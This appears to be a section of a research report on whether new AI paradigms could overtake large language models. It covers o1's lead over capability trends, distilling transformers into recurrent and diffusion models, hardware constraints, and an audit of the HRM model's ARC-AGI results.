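Claude 3.5 Sonnet still held the record when o1-preview scored 135.9, 84 days later. If p is the number of points by which the record would normally rise in a year, AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity gives

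years ahead of trend = (135.9 − 130.0) / p − 84/365

The result depends heavily on which earlier trend supplies p.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-preview's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Records from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | About 1½ years |
| Epoch's fit to records from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | About 6 months |

The first trend is slow because it starts at a peak, GPT-4. That model led the index for 352 days, by far the longest lead Epoch AI has found, and later models passed it by small margins. The second trend includes the years before GPT-4, so the climb to GPT-4 counts as ordinary progress. It comes from an analysis in which Epoch AI found that the record rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

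The longer trend is the fairer comparison, because occasional large steps were already normal for LLMs. In early 2022, GPT-3.5 raised the record from 110.0 to 118.6 in under seven weeks, a bigger step than o1-preview's. But the scores from that period rest on few tests and are very uncertain.

In the September 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI gives o1-preview's score a 90 per cent interval of 132.2 to 139.3, so at 8.3 points a year its lead could be anything from two weeks to almost eleven months. The new edition also lowers the pace since GPT-4 to 3.0 points a year, which would raise the first estimate to about 20 months.

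A deeper problem with converting index points into years is that the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the scale. *General capability*, a forum essay, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100.

We can avoid this problem by asking when models built without reasoning training reached the same score, since that requires only a ranking. In the September 2026 edition, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched o1-preview in February 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it later that month. Models without reasoning training were thus about five months behind, close to the lower estimate in the table. The true gap may have been longer if the developers of those models had learned something from o1.

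The full o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024. That was about one year ahead of the trend projected from the June record at 8.3 points a year, or 3.4 years ahead at 3.3 points a year. Both are well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

### The change of slope

After they appeared, reasoning models also improved faster than other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and compared how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

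In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that scores on its index rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning trend line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. If we extend the non-reasoning line to June 2026, it reaches about 144, while the reasoning line reaches 162. Only about a quarter of that 18-point gap existed at o1-preview's release, and the rest came from the reasoning line's steeper slope.

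The comparison somewhat overstates the gains from reasoning training. Nobody worked as hard on the older approach after 2024, and Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also includes gains from better data, larger models and other improvements. Developers also made several related changes within the same few months, including using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning of every kind.

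The start of the acceleration is harder to date. Epoch AI's earlier analysis puts it at 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. If that date is right, reasoning models didn't cause the acceleration. But the analysis forced the old and new trend lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. If we extend the two lines from the September 2026 update backwards, they cross in early February 2024. This kind of fit would therefore show a jump in September 2024 followed by faster progress as a bend several months earlier. Epoch AI also cautions that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

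### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues (2025) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have grown faster in 2024. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and found a larger speed-up.

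| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year. Doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

This measure shows a change of pace but hardly any jump when o1-preview arrived. On the original tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes in September. At the old rate of doubling, the horizon would have been about 25 minutes by then. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without reasoning training, reached 30 minutes in October, and the full o1 reached 39 in December. The intervals around these figures overlap widely, so o1-preview may have been somewhat ahead or behind. Still, METR's tasks alone gave no reason to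 think that a new method had suddenly moved ahead of the old one.

Part of the steeper trend comes from METR's choice of tasks. The revision cut the estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35 per cent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which makes the trend steeper. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and says that AI agents do worse on messier ones.

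METR's tasks and much of Epoch's evidence come from programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Epoch found no acceleration on only one measure, WeirdML V2. It also tests programming, but it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on such conditions, which may explain the difference. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a modest change.

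### How soon rivals caught up

OpenAI's lead didn't last long. The table uses the scores from Epoch AI's comparison of how long each model held the record.

| Model | Developer | Released | Index | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 135.9 | 0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 130 |
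| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | 165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 144.9 | 194 |

DeepSeek passed o1-preview after a little over four months, but by then OpenAI had released the stronger o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record. OpenAI had led with its new method for about six and a half months. That was shorter than GPT-4's lead of almost a year, but much longer than the median lead since GPT-4, which has been about seven weeks.

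Rivals could move quickly because they already had good language models to build on. DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary LLM, in December 2024. It trained V3 further to produce R1, which came out less than a month later and scored 6.7 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations and that the further training for R1 added 6 × 10^23, or 18 per cent. At 8.3 points a year, the same gain would have taken nearly ten months.

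GPT-4.5 scored two points lower than R1, even though Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 3.8 × 10^26 operations to train it, about 95 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. These figures cover only training. R1 writes much more before it answers, which shifts some of the computation from training to each later use.

Comparing V3 with R1 is also a rough test of Christiano's expectation that no cheaply found innovation would soon help more than a fourfold increase in compute. OpenAI used about 18 times as much training compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, and the score rose by 11.8 points. Even if the extra compute caused the whole gain, a fourfold increase would have added only about 5.6 points, less than DeepSeek gained from R1's extra training.

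However, the innovation may have been expensive to find. In its notes to the podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Sequoia Capital calls the combination of LLMs with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a long-standing "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. If so, R1's extra training was cheap only because many researchers had already done the searching.

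### An addition to the incumbent

o1 is arguably a poor test because it was never a challenger to the incumbent paradigm. Its core is still an LLM that learned from text. The programmer Simon Willison describes the new models in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick from 2022.

This makes it much less surprising that o1 started ahead of the frontier. A developer who adds a training stage begins with nearly everything the old model can do, and can keep selling the old model if the new one is worse. DeepSeek began the work on R1 with a model that already scored 133. The developers of a different core algorithm wouldn't automatically have a strong model to build on, so o1's early lead is weak evidence about whether a replacement would begin ahead or behind.

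Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning models quickly, but they only had to learn a new way of training the kind of model they already had. If a challenger required different chips, software and expertise, rivals might take much longer to copy it, and its inventors could stay ahead for longer than OpenAI did.

But the case does show that a change of method can still matter in a field where companies already spend billions on improvement. The gain is something like six months at first and grows as the method matures. The case also counts against the pattern from chess, where years of careful tuning left AlphaZero little room for a large lead. Companies had already worked hard on LLMs' mathematics and programming, yet reasoning training helped most in those areas. The ability to check answers automatically may therefore be a better predictor of where a new training method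 will help than the amount companies have already spent there.

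## What could a new paradigm take over from the incumbent?

DeepSeek could build R1 quickly because it already had a finished language model. The developers of a different kind of AI couldn't just add a training stage to an LLM, but they could take over some of the trained networks, chips, software, training data and research staff that AI companies have spent years accumulating.

How much a new paradigm could take over depends mainly on how closely it resembles an LLM. Trained weights are the hardest asset to transfer, because they are settings for one particular network. Chips and software suit a wider range of methods. Text and practice problems can help almost any program that learns from language. Researchers and AI systems that do research can work on any method.

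### Why attention is replaceable

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then process the information at each word separately. Developers who want to give a new design an old model's knowledge usually keep the MLPs and replace some or all of the attention layers.

Their motive is cost. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query with the key of every token so far and turns the results into weights that add up to one, an operation called softmax. It then uses those weights to average the values:

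output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ

The layer has to store every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. Without the softmax, each weight is simply the product of a query and a key, and the layer can keep a running total instead:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

output = Sₜqₜ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and S is a grid of numbers that summarizes the text so far. S stays the same size however long the text gets, so this method, called linear attention, loses detail as the text grows, as an LSTM does. Newer recurrent layers, such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, add controls for how quickly old information fades and how strongly the layer records new information.

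The formulas for an attention layer and its replacement both use queries, keys and values, so developers can copy the weights that produce them from the old layer into the new one. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) warn that copying alone gives poor results, because attention depends heavily on the softmax. To compensate, they gave the new layers a larger memory and trained them.

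### A conversion, step by step

That extra training is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal states of another (the teacher). Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, describe a cheap way to do it:

1. Copy the whole transformer, but put a recurrent layer in place of each attention layer. Start the new layer with the old one's weights wherever the two have matching parts.
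2. Feed the old and new layers the same input, and train each new layer to reproduce the old one's output. This takes about 100 million tokens of text.
3. Train the whole student to give the same probabilities for the next token as the teacher, using another 250 to 700 million tokens.
4. Train the student on longer passages for about 100 million tokens.

In the third step, the training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

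divergence = Σ p(teacher) × log(p(teacher) / p(student))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and it reaches zero only when the two models agree completely.

The largest model that Goldstein and colleagues converted was a version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights. The conversion cost less than $2,000, and the second and third steps took about 61 hours on eight AMD chips. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the original scored 83.4 and the converted model 77.5. Guessing would score 25, so the converted model kept 90 per cent of the original's lead over chance, or (77.5 − 25) / (83.4 − 25).

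The researchers suspect that this works because most of a transformer's knowledge sits in its MLPs, which the student inherits. When they gave the new layers random weights instead of the teacher's attention weights, the student did consistently worse but still surprisingly well. But freezing the MLPs during the third step made the student significantly worse, apparently because the rest of the network has to adapt to the new layers. Skipping the second step also left the student much weaker, even after longer training.

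### What the first conversions lost

Two experiments from 2024 showed that a new kind of model could do better by inheriting from an existing one than by training from scratch. *Transformers to SSMs* (Bick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a method called MOHAWK to turn Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights, into a recurrent model. The method first matched the grids that determine how much each token influences the others, then matched the layers' outputs. After training on 3 billion tokens, the new model scored 71.7 per cent on WinoGrande, a common-sense test. A recurrent model that others trained from scratch on more than a hundred times as much text scored 60.9 per cent.

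The same converted model did much worse on MMLU. In Goldstein and colleagues' comparison, it scored 24.2, about what guessing would give, while its teacher scored 41.8. A version that kept four of the 24 attention layers came closer to the teacher in Bick and colleagues' own evaluation. After 5 billion tokens of training, it averaged 66.0 per cent on a selection of tests, against the teacher's 67.2.

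Wang and colleagues also kept some attention. They converted a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights using 20 billion tokens, and replaced the layers in stages, first half of them and then half of the remainder. With a quarter of the attention layers left, the model did about as well as the original on tests of chat. It also beat similar hybrids that other teams had trained from scratch on trillions of tokens. Goldstein and colleagues' comparison of several versions shows how much knowledge each stage cost:

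| Attention layers kept | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| All (the original) | 63.9 |
| Half | 55.7 |
| A quarter | 53.7 |
| An eighth | 50.8 |
| None | 45.2 |

Multiple-choice exams can also hide losses, because answering a short question relies little on the part of the network that has changed. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested earlier converted models on harder tasks, including finding a fact hidden in a long text and solving mathematical problems in many steps. A converted 7-billion-weight model from *RADLADS* found 0.1 per cent of the hidden facts, while its teacher found them all. In mathematics it averaged 10.6 per cent, against the teacher's 49.0. Raje and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Goldstein and colleagues had themselves reported weaknesses on complex tasks with long texts.

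The likely cause is that a student learns from text written by others but in use has to continue its own text. An early mistake enters its fixed-size memory and affects every later prediction. So Raje and colleagues had the student write its own answers while the teacher scored every token. They began with passages of 512 tokens and doubled the length whenever progress stalled, up to about 32,000.

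This worked much better. After 400 million tokens of such practice, a student solved 33.3 per cent of problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 17.5 per cent after the same amount of training on the teacher's answers. The full conversion took 3 billion tokens and kept a quarter of the attention layers. The students then found hidden facts as well as their teachers did. In mathematics, one kept 83 per cent of its teacher's average score and the other kept 93 per cent. Scores still fell most on the hardest problems. One student scored 92.0 on an easier set, where its teacher scored 96.4, but 52.5 on AIME 2024, where its teacher scored 73.8.

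Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues at Amazon (2026) converted larger models in *Priming*. They replaced half the attention layers in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, and the resulting hybrid beat the original by 3.8 points on tests of reasoning. The gain came from further training, because when the original transformer was given the same training, the hybrid ended within about 1 per cent of it. The new layers made the model more efficient, so it needed about half the memory and produced text up to 2.3 times as fast. The 8-billion-weight hybrid needed fewer than 150 billion tokens of training, compared with 36 trillion for the original.

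Conversion still takes skill. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taylor-Calibrate*, call it "brittle" because attention weights don't specify how quickly a new layer should forget or how strongly it should record. Developers then spend much of the training repairing a poor initialization. Conversion may also make a model less safe. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that it may weaken the instruction-following and alignment gained in post-training, and describes this as a common shortcoming of such methods. A challenger could therefore inherit most of an LLM's knowledge but less of the training that governs how it uses that knowledge.

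### From one word at a time to many at once

Diffusion language models can still use a transformer, as ordinary LLMs do, but they generate text differently. Instead of adding one token after another, a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, many at a time, using the words on both sides. This could make it faster than an ordinary LLM.

Since the layers stay the same, developers mainly have to change what information each position can use and what it predicts. At the fifth position, an LLM predicts the sixth word, while a diffusion model predicts the fifth. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) explains that an early conversion, DiffuLLaMA, reconciled the two by shifting the predictions one position.

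According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), DiffuLLaMA came close to LLaMA-2-7B, the model it started from, after fewer than 200 billion tokens of extra training, though it trailed slightly on some tests. *Dream 7B* (2025) used the design of Qwen2.5-7B and 580 billion tokens. Later conversions needed far fewer tokens. *SDAR* (2025), which fills in text one block at a time, produced working models with 20 to 40 billion tokens, though their scores were slightly lower.

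Training a converted model for longer can make it worse. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares converted models after 50 and 100 billion tokens. Between those points, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, improved on five of seven tests, while the one with 9 billion weights got worse on six of the seven, especially in knowledge and mathematics. The extra text contained a lot of code, so training on it may have replaced some of what the model had inherited with something less broadly useful. Outsiders who convert a model often have poorer text than its original developers had, and the longer they train on it, the more they risk losing what the model inherited.

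*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest conversions in this group, of models with 16 and 100 billion weights. The team treated an ordinary LLM as a diffusion model that fills in blocks of one token. They enlarged the blocks in stages to 4,096 tokens, trained the model at that size, and then shrank the blocks again to make the model efficient.

| Test | 16B original | 16B converted | 100B original | 100B converted |
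|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 47 tests | 65.8 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.2 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 69.0 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 56.8 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 79.9 | 64.2 | 87.6 | 82.3 |

The averages are close, but the converted models did worse in science and logic, with smaller losses in the larger model. The converted models also had their own post-training, so the table can't isolate the effect of conversion.

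Bie and colleagues also report that diffusion models trained from scratch had typically had no more than 8 billion weights and lagged behind the best LLMs. They attribute the gap largely to less training data and less mature infrastructure. By starting from existing LLMs, they could avoid much of the disadvantage that a new method would have according to the continuity argument.

### How different can the heir be?

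All these conversions replace one part of a transformer or change how it generates text, but they keep the core learning algorithm. The converted models arguably still belong to the incumbent paradigm, so they show how a similar system could take over an LLM's abilities. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, a brain-like AI might have no MLPs to receive an LLM's knowledge and no layers whose outputs developers could match to the LLM's.

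Even a paradigm closely related to the incumbent may lose some of what makes it new when it inherits from the incumbent. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a student gains little from features its teacher lacks, because the conversion is too short for it to learn to use them. For example, some recurrent models blend each token's information with that of the token before it. This seems important in models trained from scratch, but it made almost no difference in one of the converted designs. Developers could train for longer to bring out the new features, but longer training can also erode what the model inherited, as happened with the 9-billion-weight diffusion model.

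### Chips that favour some ideas

The computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks won it when graphics cards built for video games made AlexNet possible.

Today's AI chips suit transformers well because attention and the MLPs both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). The same chips are a poor match for a sparsely connected network, as one of Byrnes's critics pointed out about the brain.

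Suppose a layer of 10,000 units feeds another of 10,000, but only 1 per cent of the 100 million possible connections exist. The network needs a million multiplications. A chip that multiplies the full grid does 100 million, 99 million of them by zero. Even if the sparse network needed only a fiftieth as many useful operations as an LLM to reach the same ability, it would take twice as long on that chip. Programmers might find a way to pack the real connections together, but somebody would have to fund that work before the method looked competitive.

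Mamba shows what that work can involve. Wang and colleagues note that a simple implementation would be prohibitively slow because it has to update a large memory at every step. Mamba's designers combined the operations into one specialised program that avoids writing out most of the intermediate results. They then changed the design itself in Mamba-2, where each part of the memory fades at a single rate at each step. This lets chips do more of the computation as matrix multiplication. Bick and colleagues report that Mamba-2's core layer runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's.

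However, the design that suits the chips best doesn't necessarily learn best. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared three kinds of recurrent layer under identical conditions, and Mamba-2, the least flexible, did worst at reasoning over long texts. To use the most flexible one at full scale, they wrote new low-level programs and a new method for spreading long texts across many chips. A large company can do this work for a promising design, but a small team might have to drop a good idea because it runs slowly.

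The hardware lottery therefore reduces the overhang for unusual new paradigms. Chips exist in enormous numbers, but some methods could use only a small part of their computing power. The lottery also pushes researchers towards designs that resemble the incumbent, the same designs that can inherit its weights.

### Data and the teacher's ceiling

A newcomer can use the incumbent's training data with fewer constraints on its own design. If Patel and Han are right that better text accounts for most of the progress in pretraining, any challenger that learns from text could benefit from that progress immediately. A challenger could also use simulated workplaces in which an AI can practise, and problems with checkable answers. Raje and colleagues took many of their mathematical problems from public collections that others had assembled to train ordinary LLMs. The best collections are private, though,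 so the incumbent's own developers have the most data to pass on to a new paradigm.

A new system can also learn from text that an LLM writes. It must be able to process text, but it doesn't need access to the LLM's weights or a similar network. However, if it is trained only to copy the LLM, training penalises better answers in the same way as worse ones, because the divergence in the conversion formula is lowest when the two systems agree.

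A stronger teacher does not necessarily produce a much stronger student. Goldstein and colleagues trained two students with 7 billion weights each, one with a teacher of the same size and the other with a teacher of 72 billion weights. The larger teacher's student did better on five of seven tests, but by at most 2.3 points. On MMLU it scored 66.7, below the other student's 68.2 and the larger teacher's 83.4. A network with 7 billion weights may be too small to hold everything the larger one learned.

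A student model can surpass its teacher if it also has another source of improvement. Stockfish's neural network could draw on deep search, and AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. A converted language model could continue with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Generating text faster would help, because the model could make more attempts in the same time. In one mathematics test, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' hybrid produced correct solutions up to 1.6 times as fast as the equivalent transformer.

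This route is less promising for the kind of AI Byrnes expects, because he thinks imitation would hinder it. He also doubts that developers could make the change gradual by adding parts of the brain's design to LLMs. He thinks that the cortex is the essential part, and that AI researchers already know about the other parts, such as learning from rewards, and use them where they help.

Greenblatt replies that an LLM does more than repeat what it has read. Training on code from random public projects, for example, makes it better in many other contexts. He thinks people learn from one another in a similar way but have much worse memories and see far less data. He doesn't mind whether this is called imitation or prediction, as long as human data makes AI progress through the range of human ability more continuous.

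The two views are closer than they sound, because Byrnes agrees that predicting what other people would say is useful. A brain-like learner could therefore use an LLM's output as a person uses books, questioning it and keeping what makes sense. It could also look things up in an LLM without learning them. Neither would give it an LLM's full ability immediately, but both would spare it from rediscovering what people already know. It is unclear how capable the learner must be before it can use an LLM in these ways.

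### Incumbent AI as research staff

An LLM can do research on a successor that has nothing in common with it. If AI systems take over much of AI research before a new paradigm arrives, whoever develops that paradigm could use them to write software, run experiments and read the literature. How much this helps depends on how much of the work they can do:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI systems speed up and s is how many times faster they make it. If they do four-fifths of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Fifteen researchers could then finish Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in less than seven months. Even infinitely fast AI systems would make it only five times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining fifth.

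Conversion looks like suitable work for such systems. Goldstein and colleagues say their method needs meticulous testing with every new design before it works well, and developers can check automatically whether a change makes a model more accurate or a program faster. Progress towards an entirely new learning algorithm is harder to check. An AI trained on today's papers may also favour today's methods, and its experiments would still compete for chips.

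Greenblatt's doubts about a quick fix from the neuroscience literature apply especially to the time before AI systems can automate AI research. If LLMs can do that first, Byrnes's scenario becomes easier to believe, because many copies of an LLM could read in days the 100,000 papers about the brain that a person would need several lifetimes to study.

The same research staff would improve LLMs too, so the challenger wouldn't necessarily gain on the incumbent in relative terms, but both would improve faster. In the toy model of the continuity argument, if AI researchers made both methods improve four times as fast, the challenger would catch up in one year instead of four.

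### Near parity from the start

In the toy model, the incumbent scores 100 + 10t after t years, and a challenger that starts from scratch scores 20 + 30t. Suppose the challenger's developers can instead use the incumbent's weights or outputs to raise its starting score to 95.

| | Starts from scratch | Starts from the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's first score | 20 | 95 |
| Time until it draws level | 4 years | 3 months |
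| Frontier after 4 years | 140 | 215 |

The frontier doesn't jump in either case, provided that people can use the challenger as soon as it draws level. Inheritance makes a smooth entry more likely, because the developers no longer have to find money for a product that works badly. But it removes nearly four years in which outsiders could have watched a weaker system improve and prepared for it to take over. At first, the inheriting challenger would look like a slightly worse copy of something people already had. They would see its faster progress only later, as happened with the transformer.

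The example assumes that the challenger can inherit the incumbent's abilities and still improve faster. Existing conversions don't yet support that, since the main advantage they have shown is efficiency. If a new design can inherit those abilities only by behaving like the incumbent, its developers may have to choose between matching the incumbent quickly and starting more slowly with more room to pull ahead.

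A more distant relative might not be able to copy an LLM's weights, but it could use the chips if its algorithm suited them, and AI researchers could help develop it. Its early versions would still be weak, as the continuity argument implies, though they might not stay weak for long.

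## Where do today's challengers stand against large language models?

Some of the designs that can inherit from an LLM are already on sale, and there are published results for several less closely related ones. LLMs improve so quickly that a challenger can beat the current models and trail new ones a year later, so a fair comparison needs results on the same task from about the same date.

The most useful common test is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every square must be right, usually within two attempts. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, uses games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that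 runs the tests, keeps some puzzles hidden so developers can't train on them.

A challenger that did well on ARC-AGI would still have to show that it could write a contract or fix a program, because a puzzle score is weak evidence of those abilities. A lack of world knowledge wouldn't explain a poor score, though, because the puzzles need hardly any.

### Hybrids that became ordinary

Researchers first promoted Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and similar layers as replacements for attention, but companies now mostly use them alongside it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combines Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers.

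In the Amazon comparison described earlier, such a hybrid reasoned about as well as an equally trained transformer while using less memory and generating text faster. Models with no attention still perform much worse.

Even mixing linear and full attention isn't always worth it. The Chinese company MiniMax used mostly linear attention in its M1 model of 2025 and went back to full attention in M2 a few months later, partly because the linear layers, which need less computation, did worse at multi-step reasoning.

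These layers lead on memory and speed, and developers have built them into LLMs, much as Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their engine. The resulting hybrids learn from text and rewards in the same way as any other LLM, and their users may not know that anything has changed.

### Diffusion models: level with the cheap ones

Diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once, have come further as separate products. The company Inception sells a line of them called Mercury, which it markets mainly on speed. In 2025 it reported that its smallest coding model generated more than 1,000 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, far faster than ordinary LLMs usually run on it.

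ARC Prize's *Results* has scores for Mercury 3 Preview alongside LLMs listed in the same month, October 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |

On the two sets of puzzles, Mercury is level with Anthropic's small, cheap model and well behind Google's best. In its review of the 2025 contest, published that December, ARC Prize (2025) gave the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 as 54 per cent, for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro. Mercury beat that score about ten months later. On this one test, diffusion trails the frontier by less than a year, a respectable result for a method with far fewer people working on it.

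On the games, however, Mercury scored only 0.17 per cent. Meta's Muse Spark Open managed only 0.42 per cent that month, so diffusion probably doesn't explain most of Mercury's low score.

Diffusion has also helped a team that wasn't trying to sell anything. The ARChitects, runners-up in the 2025 contest, had entered an ordinary left-to-right language model in 2024. They switched to a diffusion model that handles grids in two dimensions, and their results improved substantially. A grid has no natural reading order, so filling in squares in any order ought to help.

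### A very small network makes a very large claim

The challenger that attracted the most excitement was HRM, a tiny network with 27 million weights. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that it solved 40.3 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting and 21.2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also solved more than half of a set of extremely hard sudokus on which the LLMs scored zero. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, with no text.

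HRM doesn't write out its reasoning. It has two small networks, a fast one for details and a slow one for planning, which Wang and colleagues modelled loosely on brain regions that work at different speeds. The computation goes like this:

1. The fast network reads the puzzle and updates its internal state twice, while the slow network's state stays fixed.
2. The slow network updates its own state once, using what the fast one arrived at. The fast network then starts again from there.
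3. After two such cycles, the model produces a complete answer grid.
4. The model feeds its internal state back in and tries to improve the answer, up to 16 times in all. A separate output estimates whether it should stop.

Each network has four layers, so at full length a puzzle passes through

4 layers × 3 updates × 2 cycles × 16 passes = 384 layers

which is far deeper than most LLMs. During training, the model gets a correction after every pass, instead of only at the end.

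The comparison with LLMs was less reliable than it looked. The figures for o3-mini and Claude match the scores for hidden puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), while HRM's score came from public puzzles. ARC Prize hasn't calibrated the two sets to be equally hard. That paper's table also lists o3, at its medium setting, at 53.0 per cent in May 2025, so the best LLMs were already well above HRM's score when the HRM paper came out.

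### What the audit found

The paper spread so widely that ARC Prize ran the model itself. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, both on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize called the first result impressive for such a small model but didn't consider the second meaningful progress. The 32 per cent is slightly below o3-mini's 34.5, so the paper's headline result doesn't hold on hidden puzzles. But if HRM had merely overfitted the public set, its score would have fallen much further, to perhaps 10 per cent.

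The auditors then tested which parts of the system produced the score, and found that the brain-inspired part mattered least. When they replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the score came within about 5 points of the original, even though nobody had tuned the transformer. HRM also uses more compute than the transformer, which may explain some of the difference.

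The repeated passes mattered far more. Allowing one round of improvement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from the passes used during training. A model trained with 16 passes but tested with only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

The training data matter most for this report's question. HRM learned from the example pairs of 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which Wang and colleagues then tested it. This is fair, because the model never saw the test answers, and a person solving a puzzle also gets to see the examples. But the model learned most of what it knew from the examples in those 400 puzzles. When the auditors trained it on them alone, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when it was trained on all 960.

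When HRM answers a puzzle, its input is the new grid and an identification number, without the example pairs. It has to learn during training which rule goes with each number. ARC Prize describes this as using training to write a small program for each puzzle into the weights. HRM can't solve a puzzle that had no number in training, so it must be retrained for every new batch.

HRM's remaining contribution after the audit is a useful training trick, repeated correction, within a narrow system. HRM is far from being a general reasoner or a new learning algorithm, and both of its networks are transformers.

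### Smaller still

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the trick and dropped most of the rest. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network with two layers and about 7 million weights. It keeps three things in view: the question x, its current answer y, and a scratchpad z. It updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer once:

z ← network(x, y, z), six times

y ← network(y, z), once

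It does this three times per improvement step and takes up to 16 steps. One of its two states holds the answer and the other holds the intermediate work, so explaining why there are two requires no analogy with the brain.

She also changed the training so that it runs back through a whole round of updates. HRM's training had corrected only the last of its updates, on the assumption that the earlier ones had settled by then, although they mostly hadn't. On the hard sudokus, this change alone raised TRM's score from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent, compared with 55.0 for HRM.

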